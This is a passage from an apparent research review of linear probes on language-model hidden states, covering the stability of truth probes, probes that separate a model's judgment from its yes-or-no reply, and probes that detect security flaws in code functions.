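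The models' answers were far less stable. When Dies and colleagues told the models to treat invented statements as true, the models typically withdrew about half of their earlier "true" answers about cities and 49% to 67% of those about definitions. With fictional statements, they withdrew 17% to 34% of their "true" answers on each of these subjects.

The two tests changed different things, so the results don't show that the models' internal record of the facts stayed stable while their answers wavered. Relabelling changed only the probe and left the hidden states as they were, whereas new text in the prompt could change the hidden states. To compare the tests fairly, researchers would have to apply the original probe to the hidden states from the new prompts.

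The statements that lost their "true" label help identify the less stable facts. Many involved rare words such as "ptomaine", or names with more than one meaning, such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio. Others were borderline claims, such as "A violin is a string", which lost the label in 12 of the 21 models. Borderline claims resemble evaluative judgments because their truth depends partly on how strictly one applies a word.

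### Whether the same answer has the same internal support

A model can correctly answer two versions of a question while its hidden states differ. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in 16 models, using 4,411 facts and mathematics problems. They presented each item in its original wording, in paraphrase, and in other formats, contexts and languages, and recorded the hidden state just before the answer.

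Any such change might move the hidden states for every item in a similar way. Shi and colleagues therefore used other items to estimate this shared movement as a combination of rotation, rescaling and shift, and removed it. They divided each item's remaining movement by the typical distance between two items of the same type to get *d*, and defined the item's "latent state stability" as 1/(1 + *d*). An item with no remaining movement scores 1, and one whose remaining movement equals the typical distance scores 0.5.

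Average scores for facts ranged from 0.30 to 0.64, and in nine of the 16 models they were below 0.5. In those nine models, asking for a fact in a different way moved its hidden state, on average, further than the typical distance between two facts. The models still answered most of the factual questions correctly, so much of the movement probably reflected things other than the answer, such as wording or language. A truth probe reads only one direction, so this movement might not affect it.

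The shared movement that Shi and colleagues removed made up 93–96% of the total movement, measured by squared distance. This shared movement is a more direct problem for a probe trained on one kind of prompt, because a uniform shift could put states on the wrong side of the probe's cutoff, and a rotation could also change their ranking.

Stability was related to accuracy within a model. Among items that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in their original wording, it answered 83.8% of the more stable ones correctly in other versions, compared with 66.3% of the less stable ones. A second measure, "knowledge topology stability", tracks whether the items of one type that lie closest together under one wording also do so under another. Accuracy was 90.1% for question types with high scores and 65.8% for types with low scores. But this measure scores whole question types, so some types may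 simply be both easier and more stable.

A model can have a high stability score without knowing the answer. Gemma 3 1B had a stability score of 0.68 on the mathematics problems but solved only 2% of them, so its hidden states must have represented the problems consistently without containing the solutions. All 16 models had higher stability scores for mathematics than for facts. This doesn't fit the idea that recalled answers have more stable internal representations than computed ones. However, the mathematics prompts included a fixed set of worked examples, which may have affected the comparison.

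Shi and colleagues also copied hidden states from the original question into another version of it. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the copied state came from a different item of the same type. Between 40% and 50% of the way through the model, however, the two rates were almost equal, at 38% and 36%. Late hidden states help determine the answer, but they are so close to the output that they may mostly contain the answer itself.

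### Recall and truth

A model's strong associations may lead it to a wrong answer. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but a model might answer Chicago because it associates him with the city where he worked. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared errors like this with wrong guesses about people about whom a model has little stored information. They had two models complete 12,293 factual prompts, then sorted the wrong answers by how much the model's predictions changed when they blocked attention to the subject's name. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to an association with the subject.

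Methods for detecting errors from LLaMA-3-8B's internal activity worked well on the guesses (AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93) but poorly on the errors caused by association (0.48 to 0.69). Cheang and colleagues concluded that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. Their way of sorting the errors guarantees that associated errors will resemble correct recall to some extent. But they also disrupted the hidden states directly, at the subject and at the end of the prompt, and found that correct answers and associated errors depended on them in similar ways.

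These errors are a particular concern for well-known subjects, which researchers would naturally choose for comparison. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, associated errors made up 14% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers, compared with 1% among the least-read subjects. The usual datasets for truth probes may contain few such cases. Azaria and Mitchell's method of swapping table rows will rarely produce a false statement whose terms are as closely associated as those in "Obama was born in Chicago." The middle-layer probes that handle negation must detect more than an association between two names, but they might still classify a false statement as true when the association is strong.

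A probe for recall would be harder to interpret for judgments than for facts. A model can't recall whether a new function is secure, but it may recall that functions like it usually are. If the function is a textbook login routine with one check removed, the probe might give the same high reading as for the original. A low reading on a question about someone's birthplace usually means that the model is guessing, but on a question about an unfamiliar function, it could also mean that the model is working out the answer from the code, as a good reviewer should.

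### How steady the yardstick is

Facts are a good basis for comparison when they are familiar and unambiguous, take a single step of recall, and have no tempting false alternative. The probe should also be applied to the middle or later layers of a fairly capable model. Under those conditions, negation is no longer the obstacle it was in 2023. The ranking of true statements above false ones is more reliable than any one statement's score, which irrelevant text can change considerably. None of these experiments tested long conversations or personas, which could change the scores further.

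Researchers should therefore test probes for judgments and probes for facts under the same changes of prompt. Suppose translating the prompts lowers the AUROC of a probe for adequacy from 0.95 to 0.80, and that of a probe for facts from 0.99 to 0.85. The drops, 0.15 and 0.14, are so similar that translation could account for nearly all of the instability. Researchers should also include facts that require several steps, such as the count of German cities. If judgments are less stable than simple facts but as stable as these, the difference may come from the amount of computation required rather than from evaluation.

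## Does a judgment survive a change in how the answer must be given?

Some changes to a prompt shouldn't change a model's judgment. Asking "Is this answer incorrect?" instead of "Is this answer correct?" changes the word the model should reply with, but not the answer it is judging. Models don't always change their reply accordingly. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether using a tool would be wise, then reversed the question, for example by asking whether it would be unwise. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered "No" to both. We can't tell from the answers alone whether these models judged the tool use differently each time or whether a tendency to say "No" hid their judgment.

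Jang and colleagues distinguish a judgment from the verdict that expresses it, and they looked for the judgment in the models' hidden states. They studied three yes-or-no judgments: whether an answer is correct, whether one statement follows from another, and whether a chatbot's response is safe. For correctness, four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exams in many subjects), ARC-Challenge (science) and TriviaQA. Each model then saw a question with its own answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. Two combinations of model and dataset had too few wrong answers to use, which left 14. To study whether one statement follows from another, they used ANLI, a set of difficult inference problems. For safety, they used BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe.

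Their probe was a difference of averages, trained on the final layer's hidden state just before the verdict, with the instruction "Answer Yes or No". Changing only the form of the reply did little harm. When the model had to reply with A or B, or with a sentence, the probe scored on average within 0.009 of one trained for that format. But its AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.640 when "No" meant correct, and to 0.650 when the question was whether the answer was incorrect.

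### Removing what changes with the instruction

Jang and colleagues repaired the probe by finding which parts of the hidden state change with the instruction. They gave a model the same question and answer under two instructions and subtracted one hidden state from the other. Only the instruction had changed, so the difference had to come from it. They repeated this for many inputs and subtracted the average difference from each result. This loses nothing important, because a shift that is the same for every input can't change how a probe ranks the inputs. They then found the directions along which the remaining differences varied most, and kept those that were almost the same when computed separately on two halves of the data. This usually left about eight directions, out of several thousand dimensions.

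If *E* is the matrix with these directions as its columns and *w* is the probe's direction, then *EEᵀw* is the part of *w* that lies along those directions. Jang and colleagues subtract this part from *w* to get the corrected probe, (*I* − *EEᵀ*)*w*.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, *w* is (0.6, 0.8), and *E* contains one direction, (0, 1). A correct answer produces the state (1, 1) under the ordinary question and (1, −2) under the negated one. The plain probe scores the answer 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 under the ordinary question and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.0 under the negated one, so it classifies the same answer as correct and then as incorrect. Subtracting the part of *w* along *E*, (0, 0.8), leaves (0.6, 0), so the corrected probe scores the answer 0.6 under both questions.

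Suppose an incorrect answer has the opposite states, (−1, −1) for the original question and (−1, 2) for the negated one. The plain probe scores it −1.4 and 1.0, so it ranks the incorrect answer above the correct one when the question is negated. The corrected probe scores it −0.6 both times and keeps the right order. In this example, the first number in each state depends only on whether the answer is correct, while the second is positive whenever the right reply is "Yes", for either question.

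Finding *E* requires no labels, but training *w* does, so "label-free" in the paper's title applies only to how the removed directions are found. Jang and colleagues also excluded the instructions they tested from the data used to find *E*. For example, to correct the probe for negated questions about correctness, they used negated questions about inference and safety, along with five ordinary reply formats.

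### How well the corrected probe works

The table shows average AUROCs. For the models' own answers, Jang and colleagues calculated AUROC from the difference between the model's scores for the two possible replies. The last column gives results for a probe trained on labeled examples from the condition being tested, which shows how much a probe of this kind can recover.

| Judgment and instruction | Model's own answer | Plain probe | Corrected probe | Probe trained on this condition |
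|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: ordinary question | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| Correct: negated question | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correct: "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Correct: "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Correct: 0 means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Follows: ordinary question | 0.864 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
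| Follows: negated question | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safe: ordinary question | 0.894 | 0.903 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
| Safe: negated question | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

For inference and safety, the plain probe performed at chance when the question was negated, and the correction restored nearly all of its performance. Removing eight random directions made no difference. A probe trained on labelled examples in two reply formats, with A and B swapped, did almost as well as the corrected probe on the negated correctness question (0.794), so the method's main advantage is that it needs fewer labels.

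The averages combine two opposite kinds of failure. On trivia, Qwen2.5-14B's own answers were about as good under the negated question (0.853) as under the ordinary one (0.855), but the plain probe fell to 0.174, a near-complete reversal. On exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B's own answers to the negated question were mostly the wrong way round (0.351), while the plain probe still scored 0.733. In general, the plain probe failed when the model followed the reversed instruction. When the model didn't follow it, the model's own answers failed instead. We should expect this if the plain probe partly detects the word the model is about to output.

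This test, which Lu and colleagues' judgment axis still needed, distinguishes a probe of assent, whose output should reverse when the question does, from a probe of assessment, whose output should not. The plain probe behaves like a mixture of the two. The corrected probe scored 0.829 and 0.767 in the two cases above, so it behaves much more like a probe of assessment.

### Depth and steering

Changing how the answer must be given lowers the plain probe's score late in the network. Halfway through the layers, the probe scored about the same under the ordinary question (0.786), the negated question (0.783) and the instruction that "No" means correct (0.781). Three quarters of the way through, it scored 0.818 under the ordinary question and 0.756 under the other two. At nine tenths, it scored 0.813, 0.632 and 0.648, respectively. A researcher could therefore avoid most of the drop by using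 a middle layer, though the corrected probe scored somewhat higher on the negated question at three quarters of the depth (0.818) than the plain probe did halfway through.

Poulis and colleagues found that their probes handled negated statements only from the middle layers onwards. If both results hold generally, the best layers to probe for a judgment are those after the model has processed a statement's meaning and before it prepares its reply.

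Jang and colleagues also steered the models by adding the plain probe's direction three quarters of the way through the layers. Each step was one standard deviation of the hidden states along that direction. One step multiplied the odds of the reply meaning "correct" by about 11 when the replies were Yes and No, by 3.7 when A meant correct, and by only 1.6 when B meant correct. Random directions had almost no effect. Moving from one step below the normal state to one step above raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points for Yes and No and by 2.7 points when B meant correct, so steering rarely reversed a verdict.

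If the direction carried only the judgment, its effect should be similar in every format, unless the models are worse at turning a favourable judgment into "B". The unequal effects suggest that the direction also carries information about the reply. Steering with the corrected direction would be a better test of whether the models use the judgment, but the experiment used only the plain one.

### When two verdicts disagree

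A model contradicts itself if it says "Yes" both when asked whether an answer is correct and when asked whether it is incorrect. Such contradictions were common. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts under the two wordings agreed for only 22% of the science questions.

To find out what the hidden states held in these cases, Jang and colleagues trained a probe on the model's own verdicts on the ordinary question, right or wrong. They removed the same kind of directions as before and applied the probe to hidden states from the negated question. The probe predicted the model's verdicts on the ordinary question with a median AUROC of about 0.92, but predicted those on the negated question at only 0.675. Where the two verdicts disagreed, the probe still predicted the ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.953. Jang and colleagues conclude that the judgment stayed the same but the model failed to express it.

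That is a reasonable explanation, but the test favours the ordinary verdict, because the probe learned to predict it. Training a probe on verdicts from the negated question and testing it on the ordinary one would show whether the same thing happens in reverse. The probe might also be detecting something simpler present under both questions, such as how familiar the answer sounds. If the model relied on familiarity to answer the ordinary question and handled the negated one badly, the results would look the same.

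### Before and after the question

These experiments also bear on the view that a model forms a judgment only when something calls for it. The prompts presented the question and the proposed answer before asking whether the answer was correct, so Jang and colleagues could train separate probes at points before and after that request. The AUROC was 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer, 0.812 at the end of the judgment question, and 0.818 just before the verdict. The probe just before the verdict did better than the earliest one in all 14 combinations of model and dataset.

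Without retraining, the earliest probe had an AUROC of 0.703 and then 0.730 at the later positions. So the direction that predicts correctness before the question still predicts it afterwards, but much less well than a direction trained there. The model seems to represent something new once it receives the question, or to represent the same thing differently.

This is some evidence for the view, but 0.741 is well above guessing, so a good deal of information about correctness was present before anyone asked for a judgment. Some of it may be about the question's difficulty, since models get hard questions wrong more often. Difficulty can't explain the later readings, because the probe just before the verdict scored 0.885 when Jang and colleagues used correct and incorrect answer options from the datasets instead of the models. Repeating that test before the judgment question would show how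 much of the 0.741 comes from assessing the answer.

The rise to 0.812 could also be due to the choice of layer. All three readings came from the final layer, where the hidden state mostly serves to predict the next word. At the end of an answer, the next word has little to do with whether the answer is right. A middle layer might contain the same assessment at that point, in a form that the final layer has dropped. If readings from the middle layers rose just as much, the evidence that the question prompted the judgment would be stronger.

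### A model that always says yes

A model can also give a wrong verdict because its cutoff for saying yes is in the wrong place. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems. Each consisted of premises and a proposed conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by a single change of meaning, such as an added negation. The model answered "YES" to every problem, so it was right on exactly half of them. A linear probe on its 18th layer, tested on kinds of argument the probe had not been trained on, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

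Just before it replies, the model computes a score for "YES" and a score for "NO". The gap between them (YES minus NO) separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe, so the information was already present in the model's output scores rather than hidden. Suppose the gaps are 5 and 4.5 for two valid conclusions and 4 and 3.5 for two invalid ones. The ranking is perfect, but every gap is positive, so the model answers "YES" to all four. Subtracting 4.25 from each gap would make all four answers correct. In the experiment, the average gap was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and subtracting a single number, chosen using other kinds of argument, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly by moving the gaps towards zero.

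A probe therefore needs to outperform the model's own scores, not just its printed answers. The probe's advantage over those scores was 0.076 for the small model and about 0.01 for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

A misplaced cutoff can't explain the failures Jang and colleagues found, because the AUROCs they report for the models' answers don't depend on a cutoff. A fall from 0.788 to 0.665 means the ranking itself got worse. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) makes the same point about models whose answers rank items worse than chance. Villuri and colleagues also found worse-than-chance ranking when they replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters. In one arrangement, the 4-billion-parameter model's scores had an AUROC of 0.03.

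They also checked what their probe was detecting. When they removed the premises, which makes it impossible to tell whether a conclusion follows, a probe still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded on its own. Plausibility helped little for conclusions that used the same words with the roles swapped, where the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. That difference is better evidence of a judgment about the argument than the headline figure of 0.964.

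In another task, the model had to check a proposed final position for an ant after a series of moves on a grid. The position alone did not indicate whether it was correct. When the ant made four to six moves, the probe scored only 0.581, so there was almost no signal for it to detect. With two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704, while the model's own scores reached 0.587.

### Negating the statement instead of the question

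Negating a question reverses the correct reply but not the judgment, whereas negating a statement reverses the judgment. A good probe's reading should therefore change when "not" is added to the statement but not when it is added to the question.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" with "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In other pairs, the statements differed only by the word "not". They made four texts from each pair by adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement, then trained probes by contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. They did this for 16 models, from 110 million to 9 billion parameters.

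One of their measures, the contradiction index, estimates how often the probe's scores imply agreeing with both claims or rejecting both. If the probe gives 0.92 to "Yes" after the safe claim, 0.14 to "Yes" after the harmful one, and 0.08 and 0.86 to the corresponding "No" texts, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20. Lower is better. A second measure, polar consistency, checks whether agreeing with the safe claim gets about the same score as rejecting the harmful one. It is close to zero when the scores match, but a probe that gives 0.5 to everything also gets zero, so the contradiction index is needed as well.

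To check that the probes responded to the meaning of "not", Sadiekh and colleagues replaced the word with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.322 on average, compared with a difference of 0.073 between negated pairs and a mixed set that included reworded ones. The word "not" appeared in about half of the safe claims and half of the harmful ones, so a probe couldn't tell safe claims from harmful ones by detecting that word alone.

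Sadiekh and colleagues treat this as evidence that models encode the difference between harmful and safe beliefs, but the separation was modest. In the larger models, only 28% of layers classified at least 75% of the claims correctly. A typical contradiction index for those layers was 0.41, compared with 0.5 for a probe that gave 0.5 to every text. The safe claims are also mostly true and the harmful ones mostly false, so a probe for truth could produce the same results. To distinguish safety from truth, the pairs would have to include true statements that are dangerous to act on, or false ones that are harmless.

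### A judgment, or information the model doesn't use?

Even a probe that passes both kinds of negation test might be detecting information that plays no part in the model's verdict. In Laubrock's study, models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, and so did classifiers that only counted words and short phrases. The models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. The hidden states may have carried those word patterns without the model ever judging that an AI wrote the text.

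Training can change how a model uses the information that probes read from it, while leaving that information largely unchanged. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to a model's training data. This improved the model's answers about newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its answers about chat messages, while what probes could read from the texts changed little. By contrast, training as assistants corrected several models' answers about negated statements. Before that training, these models had not used their information about whether the statements were true, although probes could read it almost perfectly in every model tested.

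A labelled probe can also learn a rule that the model never applied. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 models on pairs of answers in which the worse answer looked more attractive. The models agreed with human raters 46% of the time, and probes on their hidden states agreed 85% of the time. But always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 80%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes scored 69%, still well above chance. Mukherjee and Sitaram showed that editing the hidden states could change a verdict, but they say they haven't shown that the models used the information the probes found.

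Intervening on a choice that a probe can read doesn't always change the model's answer. In Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, two models answered multiple-choice questions. As soon as a model had read the last option, a probe could predict which option it would choose. Shuffling the letters showed that the prediction depended on the option's position in the list. The letter became readable only later, close to the reply. When Wong and colleagues copied in values along the probe's directions from another run, the answer barely changed if they did so at the earlier point, but changed much more if they did so just before the reply. The model may use its early choice in a form those directions miss, or the early reading may be a by-product, in which case it isn't a judgment that the model later expresses as a letter. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use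 in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found such by-products in small models trained on sequences of brackets, which used only one of three readable quantities.

The most direct evidence that models use one judgment for different kinds of reply comes from Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They compared how five models rated a text from 1 to 5 with how they chose between labels such as "Yes" and "No", and found components in the middle and later layers that contributed to both. They then copied these components' activity from a run on a text that deserved the top rating into a run that would normally end in a negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this turned at least 99% of verdicts positive in three tasks. But in the other four models, it changed at most about 4% of verdicts on whether one sentence follows from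 another.

Feldhus and colleagues blame the later components that turn a judgment into a reply, though they acknowledge that the shared components may sometimes depend on the format too. All of these changes were also from a negative verdict to a positive one, so even in Qwen2.5-7B the copied activity might have carried a general tendency to say yes. Copying it into a run with a negated question, where approval requires "No", would help settle this.

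Jang and colleagues claim only that their corrected probe shows judgment and expression to be separable in the hidden states, not that the model computes them in separate steps. The probe's readings are good evidence that a correct assessment is often available when the model's verdict is wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition would also require that a change along the corrected direction affect other behaviour, such as whether the model revises an answer. The probes in the main results were trained on the datasets' labels, not on the models' own conclusions.

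The experiments covered only yes-or-no judgments, replies of one word or a short sentence, and models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A review of a safeguard can run to several paragraphs and conclude that the safeguard is adequate for one purpose but not for another. Such a review has no single point just before the verdict at which to take a reading, and there is no simple way to reverse it.

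## Security flaws: a verdict on one piece of code, or only a comparison of two?

Most of the evidence on whether models represent claims like "this function has no security flaw" comes from pairs, although each claim is about a single function. When programmers repair a security flaw in public software, the project's history keeps the function as it was before and after the repair, and researchers have collected thousands of these pairs. The two versions share an author, a purpose and most of their text, so a probe can't use these to tell them apart. Probes are much better at picking out the flawed version of a pair than at deciding whether a single function is safe.

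### Flaw types, single functions and pairs

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on three datasets of 423, 1,618 and 4,101 pairs, each pairing a vulnerable C function with its fixed version. The researchers trained linear probes on each function's hidden states, averaged over all its tokens. Probes trained to tell one type of flaw from another, such as a memory error from a command injection, had a median AUROC of 0.877. Probes trained to tell vulnerable functions from fixed ones reached only 0.648 at the best layer.

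The probe with the higher figure can separate memory errors from command injections by what the code does, because memory errors occur in code that moves data around in memory and command injections occur in code that builds commands. The figure therefore doesn't show that the models recognise flaws. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this probe only distinguishes patterns in the code.

They then built a difference-of-averages direction from the vulnerable and fixed functions, and applied it to new pairs. In 87–88% of them, the vulnerable version lay further along the direction than its fix. Directions built from one family of flaws also ranked the two versions correctly in an average of 83.9% of pairs from other families. The same hidden states seem to contain a strong signal about security when researchers compare two versions of a function, but a weak one when they look at a single function.

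### How both results can hold

Suppose one function scores 1.3 along the direction before its repair and 0.9 after, and another scores −0.6 before and −1.2 after. The flawed version scores higher in both pairs, but no single cutoff can classify all four versions correctly, because the first function's repaired version (0.9) scores above the second function's flawed version (−0.6).

The same thing can happen across thousands of functions. Suppose the secure versions' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that each flaw adds 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.43, whatever the starting score. A flawed version outscores its fix whenever the added amount is positive. Zero is 0.5 / 0.43 = 1.16 standard deviations below the average addition, so this happens in about 88% of pairs.

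AUROC compares a random flawed function with a random secure one, usually a version of a different function. The average difference is still 0.5, but it varies much more because the two functions also differ in their starting scores. The standard deviation of the difference is √(1² + 1² + 0.43²), or about 1.48. Since 0.5 / 1.48 is about 0.34, the flawed function scores higher only about 63% of the time, which makes the AUROC 0.63. Comparing a function with its own fix cancels the variation between functions, which is larger than the effect of a flaw.

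A cutoff at 0.25, halfway between the two averages, would classify about 59% of the functions in this example correctly. It would classify both versions correctly in about 20% of pairs and both incorrectly in about 1%. In the remaining 79%, it would give both versions the same verdict, which would be right for only one of them.

Melo and colleagues conclude that information about vulnerability is easier to read as a relation between two pieces of code than as a category. That is true of what their probes could recover, but it doesn't show that the models represent a relation, because the models processed each version separately and the researchers compared them afterwards. In the invented example, each function has its own score, and the flaw contributes part of it. A weak signal about each function's vulnerability, mixed with a lot of unrelated variation, would produce the same results.

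For the same reason, these experiments don't test whether a model judges better when it has a second item to use as a standard. The view that models form judgments when asked predicts that it would. Testing this would require putting both functions in one prompt, as researchers do with pairs of tasks when they measure a model's preferences.

### What a comparison leaves out

Judging one piece of code "riskier than" another requires no threshold, but judging that something has "no flaw" or is "adequate" does. A misplaced threshold is sometimes easy to fix. Villuri and colleagues corrected many of a small model's answers by subtracting one number from all its scores. In the invented example, however, each function would need its own threshold. To set it, someone would need the repaired version to see how the function scores without the flaw, but no repaired version exists when the question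 is whether the function needs repair.

Melo and colleagues point out that code review often supplies a comparison, because a proposed change comes with the version it replaces. A tool could flag changes that move the hidden state towards the riskier side. This might be useful, but it wouldn't establish whether the resulting code is secure. A harmless edit to a function that already had a flaw would pass. Similarly, a new content filter may be clearly better than the old one and still not be good enough for its purpose.

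Judging a function on its own is difficult partly because its security can depend on the rest of the program. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined functions from the most popular datasets and found that vulnerable ones are often vulnerable only because of how the rest of the program calls them. Many of the functions labelled safe would be vulnerable if a program called them differently.

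Suppose a function copies a name into a space that holds 64 characters, without checking the name's length. It is safe in a program where all the other code limits names to 32 characters, but dangerous in one that passes on whatever a visitor types into a website. The function's text is the same in both, so no probe given only this text could get both labels right. But a version with a length check is at least as safe in either program, so a comparison of two versions can have a clear answer even when a verdict on one function doesn't.

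### What the models answer

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) compared probes with models' answers on Python code, using five models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. Wiryadi trained one linear probe per model on four types of flaw, then tested it on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other types. For the 147 vulnerabilities that programmers had fixed by changing a single function, the probes scored the vulnerable version higher than the fixed one in 61–67% of cases.

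The models' written verdicts were much less informative. When asked whether a function contained a vulnerability, the models gave the same answer for both versions in 72–97% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Written reasoning helped somewhat, but the rate never fell below 72%.

A model could give both versions the same verdict and still rank them correctly, as in most pairs of the invented example. Wiryadi therefore compared the probability of "YES" for each version. Without written reasoning or worked examples, the models gave the vulnerable version the higher probability in only 34–50% of cases, so a badly placed cutoff wasn't the only problem. With reasoning, the figure rose to 45–58%. The probes still did better for every model, by 3 to 16 percentage points, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five. These results are weak evidence that the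 probes recover something that reasoning can't.

Much larger models also tend to give both versions the same verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked 68 models about pairs of C and C++ functions. The table shows results for five of them on the same 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Both wrong |
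|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |

A coin flip for each function would get both right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%, so the difference between those two columns matters more than the first column alone. By that measure, Opus 4.8 (15.8 points) did better than the much smaller Qwen3-8B (9.5 points), although Qwen3-8B got more pairs right. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

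Sixty-four of the models gave the two versions the same verdict more often than would be expected if the verdicts were independent. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdicts mostly depend on the text the versions share. A model's verdict may depend on the kind of function, such as one that manages memory manually, and only a little on whether the necessary check is there.

### What the direction might measure instead

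*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) argues that if two pieces of code differ only in their security, a separation between their hidden states means the model represents security. But the vulnerable and fixed versions of real code rarely differ only in security, because most fixes add code.

Cichoń and Dmitruk's linear probes ranked the vulnerable version higher in 76–83% of pairs, depending on the model. But the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of pairs in the collection they used, so always calling the shorter version vulnerable would have beaten every probe they trained. Length wasn't the whole explanation, because the median was still 78% for pairs of nearly equal length. In the 125 pairs where the fix had removed code, however, the median fell to 55%, close to chance. The probes may have learned to recognise the sort of code that fixes add, such as a check on the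 size of an input. Such checks are relevant to security, but a function can contain one and still be unsafe, or be safe without one.

Melo and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own direction. They controlled for length but report those figures only for single functions, where the AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.66, so it is unclear how much of the 87–88% for pairs depends on length.

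How early the signal appears is another reason for doubt. The ranking of pairs was at full strength by the third layer, and the direction barely changed over the next twenty. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of claims requiring several steps becomes readable only much later. Deciding that a function is unsafe usually takes several steps, such as finding where an input comes from, where it goes and what happens to it on the way. A signal that is complete by the third layer probably reflects something simpler.

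Results on code correctness suggest that even ranking becomes unreliable when the items aren't near copies of each other. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) built a direction from correct programs and copies with a small fault inserted. On one benchmark, the direction separated such pairs accurately, but this didn't carry over to picking the correct program from four different attempts at the same task. Two arbitrary functions would have even less in common than those attempts, because they wouldn't share a task.

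### When the type of flaw is known

The best evidence that a verdict on a single function can be read from a model comes from probes trained to detect one type of flaw. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of nine types, using only 50 to 150 examples per type. When the prompt also contained a few solved examples, the probes classified 69%, 79% and 82% of functions correctly in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. The same models' answers were right 40–51% of the time. Wiryadi's probes also worked with a fixed cutoff on the four types of flaw they were trained on, correctly classifying 72–77% of functions in projects not used for training.

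Naming the flaw makes the question much narrower. The answer to "Is this function open to SQL injection?" mostly depends on whether the code puts a user's input into a database query without cleaning it. A model can represent that answer as a fact about the code, and the question already defines what counts as a yes. A verdict of "no security flaw" requires a negative answer for every type of flaw.

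Combining nine narrow verdicts also compounds their errors. If each probe correctly cleared 82% of secure functions and the probes' mistakes were independent, a secure function would pass all nine only about 17% of the time. Stricter cutoffs would reduce these false alarms but miss more real flaws.

Yu and colleagues also used directions of this kind to steer models as they wrote code. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of secure programs rose from 76.8% to between 82.9% and 85.7%, depending on which of four methods they used to calculate the direction. So the directions do influence what the model writes. Steering the other way should have made the code less secure, but it became slightly more secure with two of the methods and barely changed with the other two. Yu and colleagues suggest that adding the directions for all nine types together may have made them partly cancel out. Until someone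 tests that, the steering results only partly support the idea that the model relies on these directions to represent security.

### Would better probes or larger models recover the verdict?

Melo and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a small neural network and got almost the same result on single functions, with peak AUROCs between 0.635 and 0.644. This suggests that the linear probe did not fail because it was too simple. But both probes used an average over the whole function, which could dilute evidence contained in a few tokens.

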